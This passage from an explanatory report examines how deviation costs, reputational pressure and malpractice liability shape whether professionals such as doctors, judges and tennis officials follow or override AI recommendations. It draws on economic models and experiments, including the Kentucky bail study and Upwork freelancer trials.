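| "Safe", "risky" or "don't know" | 0.133 | 0.136 |

Without a deviation cost, the system should recommend "safe" when its own signal is above 0.5. If it made the decisions itself, it would choose the safe option above 0.2, but recommending "safe" four times out of five would give the professional little information. With a deviation cost of 5, the best cut-off moves to about 0.515. This recovers only about 3% of the extra loss that the deviation cost caused. The change also depends on professionals understanding the new cut-off, since a doctor who does not know about it will misjudge how informative a "safe" recommendation is.

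Adding a "don't know" message helps far more, cutting the average loss by a third, from 0.206 to 0.136. Most of that gain would occur even if there were no deviation cost, because three messages can convey more information than two. The rest comes from cases where the professional has no recommendation to contradict.

McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that a designer whose system can output "don't know" can always do at least as well as the professional alone or the system alone, provided that this message exposes the professional to no extra personal loss. A system that always outputs "don't know" leaves the professional's decisions unchanged. If the system always recommends the decision it would make alone, a professional with correct beliefs overrides it only when the expected benefit exceeds the extra personal loss, so each override is expected to improve on the system's choice. The designer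 can pick whichever arrangement is better.

Some experimental evidence supports selective advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, asked online participants to make 25 hypothetical hiring decisions and randomly varied which recommendation algorithm each participant had. Participants did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are uncertain. They outperformed both people without advice and the best algorithm by itself. This result is unusual, since a review they cite found that assisted people did best in only 16 of 53 articles comparing people, algorithms, and people with algorithms.

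The experiment used a hiring task with no patients, lawyers or voters, so it supports targeting advice at uncertain people but provides little evidence about the consequences of going against it. A November 2026 version of the paper adds that a designer who has data only on unassisted decisions should train the algorithm on the mistakes people make. An algorithm that learns only which applicants turn out well may direct its recommendations to cases that managers already get right.

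### Withholding a risk score

Many systems show a risk score and no explicit recommendation. Doctors may still read a high score as advice to test, and going against that implied advice can carry a deviation cost. This cost may grow with the score, since missing a disease after a score of 90% looks worse than missing it after 60%. If the professional already sees the full score, an explicit recommendation adds no information about the case. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the designer should then leave the recommendation out, because it can only shift the threshold.

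The designer can also withhold some scores. Suppose the two errors are equally costly, so the ordinary threshold is 50%, and the deviation cost for a missed danger is 1. A score of 51% gives the doctor almost no information, but it falls on the "safe" side of the line and lowers the doctor's threshold to 1/3, while a score of 49% leaves it at 50%. If the system hides scores close to 50%, the doctor loses a little information and decides those cases by the ordinary threshold.

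Withholding scores helps only if doctors face a deviation cost. Otherwise, it deprives them of information they would have used well. Even when they do face one, the range of withheld scores must be narrow enough that the lost information matters less than the distortion. The doctor must also interpret a missing score correctly. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that a doctor who gets no score infers a risk near 50%, but a doctor who took a missing score as a sign of danger would become cautious again.

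### The Kentucky bail study

The best field evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without changing the prediction comes from the Kentucky bail law of June 2011. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the checklist behind the risk levels. It had twelve questions, and the heaviest item was an offence allegedly committed while another case was pending, which added 7 of the 24 possible points. Scores of 0–5 counted as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high. Judges could hear the risk level but not the points, and they decided each case in a few minutes.

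Albright models how judges would respond if following the recommendation let them pass some of the blame to the legislature. Suppose money bail leads to detention half of the time, and the judge considers the blame for a new crime five times as bad as detaining someone. In the model, the judge then sets money bail whenever the risk of misconduct exceeds 0.5 × 1/5, or 10%. If the recommendation shifts half of the blame onto the legislature, the threshold doubles to 20%.

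The data cover about 131,000 cases decided between March 2011 and June 2013. The law made other changes too. It directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright excluded those offences.

The first research design compares changes over time in low- and moderate-risk cases, which received the new recommendation, with changes in high-risk cases, which did not. Anything that affected all bail decisions that summer should show up in both groups and cancel out. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk cases relative to high-risk cases, from a base of 31%, which is the increase of about 50% mentioned earlier. The two groups had shown no sign of diverging before the law. Release increased at every score from 0 to 13, and the proportional increase was larger near the cut-off. It was about 10 points on a base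 of 18% at a score of 13, compared with 15 points on a base of 60% at a score of 0.

The other design uses only cases close to the cut-off. After the law, defendants scoring just below 14 points received lenient bail 12.7 percentage points more often than those just above it. The recommendation cannot explain the whole gap, because judges also heard "moderate" instead of "high" for defendants below the line, and defendants above it were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. But both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, an increase of about 40% over the 16% of cases at 14 points that received lenient bail.

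Actual release rates seem to have changed less. The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that the pretrial release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky rose only from 63% to 67% after risk assessment became mandatory. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Part of the difference probably comes from defendants who would otherwise have paid money bail, and so avoided the payment but would have been released either way.

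### Whether the judges had learned something new

Another possible explanation is that the law gave some judges new information about defendants by requiring them to consider risk levels. The 6.2 points would then reflect the effects of both the prediction and the recommendation.

To estimate how often judges were already using risk levels before the law, Albright looks at the line between low and moderate risk. The label changes there but the recommendation does not, so any jump in bail decisions at that line comes from judges hearing the label. The jump was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, when every judge was supposed to hear the label. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an estimate of about 80%.

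That figure limits how much the new information could have mattered at the higher cut-off. If the whole 6.5-point gap before the law came from the label, and only 80% of cases used it, the label's full effect was at most 6.5/0.8, or about 8.1 points. Extending the label to the remaining 20% of cases, as the law did, therefore adds no more than 1.6 points. That leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation, which is the 30–40% increase given earlier. These bounds apply only to cases near the cut-off. The 50% figure for the whole low- and moderate-risk group can't be corrected in this way, because there is no way to tell from the data how judges respond to hearing a risk level compared with hearing none.

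For the wider group, Albright uses a different check, based on the roughly 7% of cases in which the defendant faced a misdemeanour charge and had a score of zero, meaning no earlier convictions, missed court dates or other listed risk factors. Any judge could quickly tell that these defendants were low risk, so if the law worked by informing judges, it should have changed little here. But lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from a base of 66%.

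The 80% estimate depends on the gaps measured before the law, which are imprecise because that period lasted less than three months. The correction also assumes that judges used risk levels equally often at both lines. The estimate for cases near the cut-off fell from 50% in Albright's March 2024 draft to 40% in the November 2024 version and 30–40% in April 2025. The check on the lowest-risk defendants does not rely on these calculations, and its result is harder to explain by information alone.

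Other research also suggests that recommendations influence decisions. Albright cites a study of sentencing guidelines in which officials' arithmetic mistakes made some recommendations too high or too low. Sentences rose or fell with the mistaken recommendations, even among otherwise similar cases. Release rates at the American immigration agency ICE fell by half after it stopped recommending release, though the agency's risk predictions changed at the same time.

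None of this establishes why judges responded. The 2024 drafts of Albright's paper described the recommendation as giving judges "reputational cover". The latest abstract says more broadly that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions", which is also consistent with loss aversion.

Reputational cover encourages leniency, whereas the penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's main example encourages caution. Cover makes the consequences of a missed danger milder than usual for a professional who followed a "risky" recommendation, while the penalty makes them harsher than usual for one who went against a "safe" recommendation. In both cases the error has worse consequences for the professional when made against advice than in line with it, but the Kentucky study tested only cover. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so the study cannot show how judges would have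 treated advice to detain.

### When a deviation cost helps

So far we have assumed that the professional estimates the risk correctly and weighs the two errors as the designer would. If either assumption fails, a deviation cost may improve decisions.

Suppose the system flags a patient whose true risk is 30%, but an overconfident doctor estimates it at 15%. With the ordinary threshold of 20%, the doctor sends the patient home, and the expected loss is 0.30 × 4 = 1.20. A deviation cost of 5 lowers the threshold to 10%, so the doctor orders the test, and the expected loss is 0.70. Fear of being wrong against advice therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.50, twice the amount it added for the patient whose risk really was 15%.

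Whether heavier consequences for errors made against advice help overall depends on how often each kind of case occurs. If the doctor estimates a 15% risk of a bleed for a group of flagged patients, but more than a third of them really have a 30% risk, extra testing saves more than it wastes. At exactly one third, the average risk in the group is 20%, which is the ordinary threshold for testing. For any mixture of patients, a lower threshold helps if more than 20% of those whose treatment it changes have a bleed. A hospital can check this when the extra test reveals whether there was a bleed, but a court that detains more people has no equivalent check.

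The size of the deviation cost also matters. Suppose a doctor always believes the risk to be half of what it really is. For flagged patients, a deviation cost of 5 corrects this error exactly, because it lowers the doctor's threshold for testing to a believed 10%, which is a true 20%. A cost of 15 would lower the threshold to a believed 5%, or a true 10%, and the doctor would order too many tests. Neither cost would help patients whom the system had cleared, because with Δ1 at zero the doctor would still send them home at a true risk of up to 40%.

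Overconfidence of this kind may be common. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, 90% of bail judges do worse than the algorithm when they can overrule it. Yet a penalty on every judge also discourages the other 10% from overruling it, and the penalty has to apply to the right error. A judge who detains people whom the system would release is already cautious, and a heavier penalty for releasing the wrong person would not change that.

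McLaughlin and Spiess also consider professionals who weigh the errors differently from the designer. Because judges seldom take the blame for a needless detention, their own risk threshold may already be too low. In the small Kentucky example, where the judge used money bail above a 10% risk, a legislature that preferred 20% could get it by taking half of the blame. The recommendation would then offset an existing distortion. This is an improvement only if the legislature weighs the harms of detention and crime better than the judge does, which cannot be determined from the bail data.

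A stronger penalty for deviating from recommendations can also increase compliance without improving results. Angelova and colleagues found that judges facing re-election followed more of the algorithm's recommendations to detain, but the rate at which defendants missed court or committed new crimes changed little. They conclude that this kind of public scrutiny does not lead judges to use the algorithm more effectively.

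## How observers judge overriding and following

Employers, patients and colleagues seldom know how good a professional is, so they infer it from what the professional does, which may include disagreeing with an AI system. Pay, promotion and referrals depend on what others believe about a professional's ability, so professionals make decisions partly with those beliefs in mind. Economists call this pressure "career concerns". It exists even if no patient is harmed and nobody complains, and it can push a professional towards the AI's recommendation or away from it.

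### What a disagreement suggests about ability

Suppose a head of department has a new radiologist. The radiologist is equally likely to be able, reading 95% of scans correctly, or weaker, reading 70% correctly. The AI system reads 90% correctly, and its errors are independent of the radiologist's. The head assumes that radiologists report what they see. On one scan the radiologist and the system disagree, and the head does not know which is right.

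An able radiologist is right alone in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of cases and wrong alone in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%, which makes 14% of cases with a disagreement. For a weaker radiologist the figures are 7% and 27%, or 34% in total. The chance that this radiologist is able is therefore

0.14 / (0.14 + 0.34) ≈ 29%.

After the radiologist disagrees with the system, the head's belief that the radiologist is able falls from 50% to 29%, before anyone knows whether the patient has a bleed. Agreement would have raised it to 57%. The inference is sound because weaker radiologists disagree more often, but it also hurts able ones, who disagree on about one scan in seven and are usually right when they do.

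If observers learn whether the report was correct, they can judge the radiologist by that instead of by the disagreement. Able radiologists err on 5% of scans and weaker ones on 30%, so after a confirmed error the chance that the radiologist is able is 5/35, or about 14%. This holds even if the system erred too, because that would multiply both error rates by the same 10% and leave their ratio unchanged. A correct report raises the chance that the radiologist is able to 58%, whatever the system recommended. In this example, reputation therefore passes the test of neutrality only once the outcome is known.

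A radiologist's incentive to defer therefore depends largely on how often the correct diagnosis becomes known. If it never does, and the head sees only the final report, any radiologist with doubts does better to defer, because the head's belief that the radiologist is able will be 57% rather than 29%. If it always does, an able radiologist who disagrees can expect that belief to average 44% after overriding and 28% after deferring, while a weaker one can expect 23% after overriding and 49% after deferring. Checking outcomes thus gives the able radiologist a reason to override and the weaker one a reason to defer, which is the best choice for the patient in each case.

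### Sharing the blame

Agreeing with the system can protect a professional's reputation after an error only if their errors are correlated, as in the earlier case of overlapping errors. If their errors are independent, the professional's error does not look better when the system made it too, although many people expect it to.

Suppose the system errs on 10 scans in every 100, most of them with faint bleeds. The able radiologist makes 4 of their 5 errors on those same scans, and the weaker one makes 8 of their 30. When a radiologist makes an error, the chance that they are the able one is 4/12, or 33%, if the system was also wrong, and 1/23, or about 4%, if the system was right. A missed bleed therefore damages a radiologist's reputation far more if they overrode a correct flag than if they agreed with a wrong all-clear.

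Scharfstein and Stein (1990) made this argument about managers in *Herd Behavior and Investment*. In their model, able managers tend to receive the same information because they are all picking up signs of the truth, while weaker managers receive noise. Able managers therefore tend to be wrong at the same time, so a manager who fails along with others may just have been unlucky, but one who fails alone is probably weak. This gives managers a reason to copy one another's investments, even when they have good private reasons to do otherwise. If an AI system takes the place of the other managers, the same incentive is one possible source of the deviation cost described in the last section.

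Correlated errors protect a professional who follows the system only when able professionals share a larger fraction of their errors with it than weaker ones do. If a fifth of each radiologist's errors coincided with the system's, the able one would share 1 error per 100 scans and the weaker one 6. After a shared error, an observer would then put the chance that the radiologist is able at 1 in 7, or 14%, the same as in the earlier calculation. AI systems also make errors that no able person would make, such as mistaking an image artifact for blood. A radiologist who agreed with one of those would look worse than one who had erred alone.

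### Overriding to look able

So far the head has taken every report at face value. A head who knows that weaker radiologists defer to the AI will instead see an override as a sign that the radiologist is confident enough to disagree with it.

Levy (2004), in *Anti-Herding and Strategic Consultation*, studied decision makers who know their own ability and want others to think well of it. Able people need advice less, so contradicting advice can make them look able. Levy found that these decision makers go against advice and other public information too often, and that some avoid asking for advice even when it is free.

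In *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, Weitzner (2024) applies similar reasoning to algorithms. A worker who knows whether they are highly skilled or less skilled sees their own evidence and the algorithm's forecast, then makes their own forecast. The algorithm is more accurate than a less skilled worker but less accurate than a highly skilled one. A manager sees both forecasts and later learns the outcome.

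Weitzner shows that a firm cannot sustain its best arrangement, in which highly skilled workers use their own judgment and less skilled workers follow the algorithm. If only the highly skilled overrode the algorithm, any override would prove high skill, so the less skilled would override too. But if the less skilled overrode at every disagreement, they would usually be wrong and the manager would notice. In the model's stable outcome, they therefore override some of the time. Without an algorithm, honest forecasting is always a stable outcome in the model, because the manager can judge workers only by their accuracy.

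In the radiology example, if half of all scans show a bleed and the head eventually learns the truth, the weaker radiologist in Weitzner's model overrides the system in about 35% of disagreements. Of those overrides, 79% are wrong. The weaker radiologist's accuracy is therefore 83%, compared with 90% if they always deferred. Average accuracy across able and weaker radiologists is 89%, slightly below the system's 90% on its own.

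The table gives the head's belief that the radiologist is able in each version of the example, starting from 50%.

| What the head sees | Independent errors | Overlapping errors | Weaker radiologists sometimes defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override, truth unknown | 29% | 23% | 54% |
| Agreement, truth unknown | 57% | 55% | 49% |
| Override, proved right | 58% | 75% | 80% |
| Override, proved wrong | 14% | 4% | 32% |
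| Agreement, proved right | 58% | 57% | 51% |
| Agreement, proved wrong | 14% | 33% | 6% |

In the last column, the most damaging result is an error made by following the system. Skilled radiologists almost never make this error, while weaker ones make it whenever they defer to a wrong recommendation. In the middle column, the most damaging result is instead an error that only the radiologist makes.

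A less accurate system makes the problem larger. If it were right only 80% of the time, the weaker radiologist would override in about two-thirds of disagreements. According to Weitzner, this is because overriding a less accurate system is less likely to end in an error, and because highly skilled radiologists also override it more often, so an override looks more like a skilled radiologist's choice.

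The result depends on some people being able to beat the system. If everybody knew that the system outperformed every radiologist, there would be no skilled overriders for others to imitate. The result also depends on the manager learning the outcome whatever the worker decides, an assumption that is reasonable for a sales forecast but often false for a bail decision.

The reason for the disagreement may also matter. In *Attribution and Persuasion*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish cases in which the AI noticed something the professional overlooked from cases in which both saw the same thing but interpreted it differently. A lawyer who is shown a missed clause can change their mind without conceding much about their judgment, whereas a hiring manager who accepts the AI's view that a gap in a candidate's employment means nothing has to concede that the AI understands such gaps better.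 In the paper's model, less skilled people ignore correct AI advice so that they resemble skilled people, who rely on their own interpretation.

Li and colleagues conclude that hiding the AI's reasons can improve decisions. A professional who sees only the recommendation has to allow that they may have missed something, so even skilled people defer to it more often, and deferring carries less stigma. Hiding the reasons can also make a professional more willing to gather further evidence, such as a confirmatory test. When neither effect applies, someone who cares only about being right does at least as well when the reasons are shown.

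### When evaluators can see reliance on AI

In theory, workers could face pressure either to follow the AI or to override it, so experiments are needed to find the direction in a given workplace. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers through the job site Upwork to sort blurred images into 16 categories. For each of 50 images, workers gave an answer, saw the answer of an AI they knew was 85% accurate, and could then switch to the AI's answer. The firm would invite 30% of the workers back at double pay, guided by a human resources specialist's scores.

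For a randomly chosen third of the workers, the specialist would see only how many final answers were correct. For the rest, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew the specialist was instructed to pick the people likely to be most accurate at the same task with the same AI.

| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
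| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Visible workers spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but this did not make up for the lost help. Those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When Almog took the hidden group's data and cancelled 14% of their switches at random, the benefit they got from the AI fell to almost exactly the visible group's level, so the visible group's extra overrides were about as good as ones chosen by chance.

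This fits the idea that people override the AI to look able. But unlike the highly skilled type in Weitzner's model, no worker was more accurate alone than the AI. Workers could instead have wanted to show that they could tell when the AI was wrong. With the AI's help, about a quarter of the hidden group did end up more accurate than the AI, as did 18.5% of the visible group.

Almog also looked at what workers feared their reliance on AI would reveal. Each worker could choose a compliment for their public profile, on their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgment. Among workers who expected the profile to show whether they had used AI more than average, 26% chose confidence, compared with 12% of the hidden group. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the instructions had told workers who expected this disclosure that heavy reliance might concern future employers.

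Half of the visible workers learned that the specialist already knew about their strong record on the site, but despite this reassurance they avoided the AI as much as the others did. Some said the praise had raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

The workers' fears seem to have been realistic, at least when the people judging them were workers like themselves. Almog later asked 93 rehired workers to take the specialist's place and score 20 profiles of other returning workers. Their pay depended partly on how many images a matched colleague would get right, and a higher score made a colleague more likely to be matched with them. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about 1 point, and each extra percentage point of reliance on AI lowered it by 0.36. Switching on three more images therefore lowered a colleague's score slightly more than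 getting one more image wrong. Some profiles outranked others that were ten points more accurate but had relied more on the AI.

This penalty has some logic. Of two workers with the same final accuracy, the one who switched less probably had better first answers. But the evaluators had a stake in how well their colleague would do with the AI's help, which final accuracy already measured.

People can also use AI less because they care what someone will think of them, even when that person's opinion doesn't affect their pay. In a companion study, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) offered 220 online participants a bonus that depended only on accuracy. Everyone had a short video call at the end to hear whether they had won it. Half knew in advance that the caller, a stranger, would also compare their use of the AI with the average. Their use fell by 4.5 percentage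 points and their accuracy by 2.7. They were also 55% more likely to say the call made them uncomfortable.

The freelancers in the experiments sorted blurred pictures of things like bears and bicycles, which is very different from reading a head scan, and their mistakes harmed nobody. The experiments do show that visibility alone can make people reject good advice. Doctors may face similar judgment from colleagues, since Almog cites a study in which physicians rated peers who relied on generative AI as weaker clinicians. But doctors also answer to patients, who have different concerns.

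### Patients who see both opinions

For *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (2025), Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher asked 1,606 American adults to imagine being screened for lung cancer. The report described a small nodule. One reading was 7 mm, with a 1–2% risk of cancer and a recommendation for another scan in six months. The other was 9 mm, with a 5–15% risk and a recommendation for more imaging immediately. Each participant was randomly assigned one of four versions of the report and then chose between the two options.

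| Version of the report | Radiologist's advice | AI's advice | Followed the radiologist | Radiologist's rating, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Wait | None | 63.0% | 7.45 |
| Both agree | Wait | Wait | 63.3% | 7.55 |
| Radiologist more cautious | More imaging | Wait | 64.5% | 7.58 |
| Radiologist less cautious | Wait | More imaging | 47.9% | 6.82 |

The radiologist gave identical advice in three of the versions and lost support only when the AI recommended more imaging. This comes close to the test of neutrality, but the AI's larger measurement is itself evidence, so a patient could reasonably want the extra imaging without thinking less of the radiologist. The ratings suggest that participants also thought less of the radiologist, and they were less willing to recommend that radiologist to family and friends.

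Nobody in this experiment learned whether the nodule was cancer, so observers were penalizing the override itself, as in the example's drop from 50% to 29%, rather than an error. On average, they penalized radiologists who called for less testing than the AI but not those who called for more. This matches the earlier prediction of a large penalty for going against a "safe" recommendation and a small one for going against a "risky" one.

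Madanay and colleagues also found that reactions varied with whether participants generally preferred more medical care or less. Those who preferred more agreed especially strongly with the more cautious radiologist, while those who preferred less agreed less strongly. But people who preferred less care did not judge the radiologist more favorably for offering it against the AI's advice. They may have trusted the AI more, or the mention of a higher cancer risk may have alarmed them.

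Participants rated the radiologist about the same with no AI as with one that agreed, so using an AI did no harm in itself. Agreement did not raise confidence either. Weitzner cites an older study in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerized recommendations, so attitudes may have changed, or they may depend on how the doctor presents the tool. The participants here were members of the public who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy, so real screening patients who had accuracy figures might react differently.

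### Reversal in public

In professional tennis, everyone can see when an official and the machine disagree, and the machine's answer settles it. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied the introduction of Hawk-Eye review in the men's game from 2006. Officials call a ball in or out without seeing Hawk-Eye's reading. If a player challenges the call, a stadium screen shows where the ball landed, and that reading replaces the call if the two differ. Cameras had recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could count the officials' original errors in 109 matches without review and 589 with it.

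Under review, officials moved their decision threshold toward calling balls in, which changed the errors they made. When a ball landed out by less than 20 mm, officials wrongly called it "in" about 25% of the time without review, and 8.6 percentage points more often with review. When a ball landed in by less than 20 mm, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 percentage points with review.

The likely reason is that having a wrong "out" call reversed is more unpleasant than having a wrong "in" call reversed. If the screen shows that a ball called in was out, the point is normally over. But a wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start a new argument in front of the crowd.

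Among balls within 100 mm of the line, challenges corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls but only 22% of wrong "out" calls. Officials who only wanted to avoid being reversed would therefore probably have shifted towards calling balls out. Instead, they shifted towards wrong "in" calls, which are more likely to be exposed but easier to live with afterwards. Within the same match, they were also more likely to call a close ball in after a review had reversed an "out" call than after a review had upheld one.

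Almog and colleagues found no evidence overall for the common worry that people grow careless when a machine will catch their mistakes. Tennis officials' error rate within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 points lower with review, a difference that could be due to chance. But on serves within 20 mm of the line, the error rate rose by 7.3 points.

The tournaments did not adopt review at random. Among only the events observed both with and without it, the shift was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically clear. The data also cannot separate embarrassment from a wish to avoid disputes. Formal career pressure seems a less likely explanation, since Hawk-Eye results did not affect officials' grades for the first couple of years.

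Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. The umpire calls each pitch a ball or a strike, and the batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately ask for the automated ruling. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps a challenge that succeeds. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, counted 8,447 challenges in 1,974 games up to late August and found that 53.6% overturned the umpire's call.

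Umpires' strike zone moved further towards the automated one than the trend of the previous eleven seasons would predict. For every type of pitch, they called far fewer strikes on balls outside the zone, but they did not become noticeably more consistent about pitches near the edge. The league also redefined the strike zone that year and put all umpires under the new system at once, so Lee and colleagues cannot say how much of the change came from the prospect of being overruled.

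After the system changed a single call from a ball to a strike, umpires called strikes more readily on that edge of the zone for the rest of the game. The researchers could no longer detect a difference by the start of the umpires' next game. The umpires seem to have been reacting to a recent correction more than learning a lasting lesson.

Players decide which calls the machine reviews, so the public sees only some of an umpire's errors. Even when a call was wrong by one to three inches, batters challenged it only about 19–30% of the time, and pitchers and catchers about 31–65%. An umpire's reversals therefore depend partly on how well players see the pitches, which makes them an imperfect way for observers to judge the umpire.

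Fans and players do not seem to want umpires who merely repeat the machine's calls. The league had also tested full automation, in which the system made every call and the umpire heard it through an earpiece. Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside Baseball* that in a 2024 league survey, 54% of players and coaches preferred challenges, 38% preferred human umpires alone and only 8% wanted full automation. Among fans, the figures were 47%, 30% and 23%.

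### Advice before a decision and review after it

A tennis official makes the call before seeing Hawk-Eye's reading, so the official can neither defer to it nor override it. If the two match, observers can infer that the official judged the ball correctly or was lucky. They can't infer the same about a radiologist whose report matches an AI flag that was already on the screen, because the radiologist may have deferred to it.

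In tennis and baseball, the machine's answer counts as the truth, so a visible reversal is a confirmed error and should lower observers' belief in the official's ability, as any other error does. In radiology, the system may be wrong, so a visible disagreement justifies a smaller loss of confidence in the radiologist, but that loss may never be corrected.

Review can also correct an official's mistake. An official who wrongly calls a ball out may be embarrassed, but the player gets the point or a replay. When a doctor wrongly overrides advice, the patient goes home with the bleed untreated. But the doctor had the warning in time to use it, so the override looks like a choice rather than a slip like the official's.

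The boundary is less sharp in practice. Workers in Almog's experiment committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, as officials do, but kept the final say, as doctors do. Advice can also feel like review. In an experiment on sepsis treatment (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*), one physician spent longer thinking about the patient because it "felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision."

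### When reputation punishes each choice

Overriding an AI tends to hurt a professional's reputation when observers assume that everyone reports their honest view and seldom learn who was right. The harm is greatest when the AI has warned of a danger and the professional takes the less cautious course, as the patients' reactions show. Even when observers learn the outcome, overriding hurts a professional's reputation more than agreeing does if able professionals and the AI tend to fail on the same difficult cases, because an error the professional makes alone then looks like incompetence.

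Deferring to the AI becomes riskier than overriding it when observers can see that the professional gave way, and when they believe that the best professionals know better than the system. A log of first and final answers shows whether someone gave way. A record of how often someone departs from the recommendation gives a rougher indication, if an employer reads it as a measure of independent thought. A professional who never departs from the recommendation may also seem replaceable.

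A radiologist can face both pressures over the same scan. A patient who reads both opinions may lose confidence in the radiologist for dismissing the AI's warning. The head of department, who sees the log, may lose confidence if the radiologist first reads the scan as normal and then accepts the warning. Both can react this way without knowing whether there was a tumour. Jurors usually know the outcome, because they judge a decision only after someone has come to harm.

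## How juries and courts treat overriding and following

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence normally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, that the doctor breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Doctors owe their patients a duty of care, so most disputes are about breach and causation. To decide whether the doctor breached the duty, a court compares what the doctor did with the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful practitioner would have done in the circumstances. If a radiologist misses a bleed so faint that most competent colleagues would also miss it, the radiologist has met the standard, even if the patient is seriously harmed.

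In the United States, a jury of laypeople usually makes the comparison after hearing experts hired by each side, while German judges rely heavily on independent court-appointed experts (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). In England a judge decides, using a test set by two cases that Berz describes. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) adds that this opinion must have a logical basis. A doctor who follows an official guideline ordinarily has strong evidence of reasonable care, and one who departs from it needs to explain why.

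The standard of care applies whether or not a doctor used AI, so in principle disagreeing with an AI recommendation could make no legal difference. But the recommendation is one of the circumstances in which the doctor acted, and following such recommendations may eventually become part of what careful doctors do.

### The prediction that standard care would protect doctors

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) made an influential prediction about how American law would treat these cases. It worked through eight scenarios, in which an AI system recommends standard or nonstandard care, its advice is right or wrong, and the doctor follows or rejects it. The patient gets the wrong treatment in four of them, but Price and colleagues expected the doctor to be liable only in the two where the doctor departed from standard care. The safest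 way to use AI was therefore as a "confirmatory tool", according to a passage from the paper quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. They saw this as a drawback, since AI is most valuable when it improves on what doctors already do.

*Artificial Intelligence on Call* (Dai and Singh, 2021) compares this rule with one that some writers expect to replace it, under which the AI's advice becomes the standard of care. The table shows whether each rule would make a doctor liable for harm to a patient.

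| AI recommends | Doctor gives | Liable if standard care is the test | Liable if the AI's advice is the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Standard care | No | No |
| Standard care | Nonstandard care | Yes | Yes |
| Nonstandard care | Standard care | No | Yes |
| Nonstandard care | Nonstandard care | Yes | No |

The first rule is neutral because it bases liability only on the care the patient received, while the second bases it only on whether the doctor followed the AI. Dai and Singh expect current practice to fall between the two, because either side in a lawsuit can use the recommendation as evidence. A doctor who gives nonstandard care against the AI's advice would then face more liability than one who gives the same care on its advice.

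In a passage that HealthExec quotes, Price and colleagues also predicted that courts would accept reliance on AI as a defence for nonstandard care "well before" they held doctors liable for rejecting its advice.

### How people rate the doctor's decision

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested the prediction on potential jurors. In March 2020, a sample of American adults each read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large. The doctor accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

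Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts get their expert opinions from doctors. The table gives the average ratings from both studies. Higher numbers mean that participants judged the decision more reasonable.

| AI recommended | Doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
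|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Nonstandard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose | Standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard dose | Nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |

When the AI recommended standard care, all four groups rated a doctor who rejected the advice as less reasonable than one who accepted it. In the later American sample, the gap was 0.71 points. When the AI recommended nonstandard care, the gap was only 0.13 points, which could easily be due to chance. Rejecting advice to give nonstandard care therefore made little difference to how reasonable the doctor seemed.

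The doctor who accepted the unusual advice and the doctor who rejected it gave different doses, however, so comparing them does not show whether people were neutral about following the AI. That requires comparing ratings of the same dose under different recommendations. Americans in 2023 rated the standard dose 5.45 when the AI had recommended it and 5.03 when it had not. For the nonstandard dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 4.74. Going against the AI therefore lowered the rating by 0.42 points for either dose.

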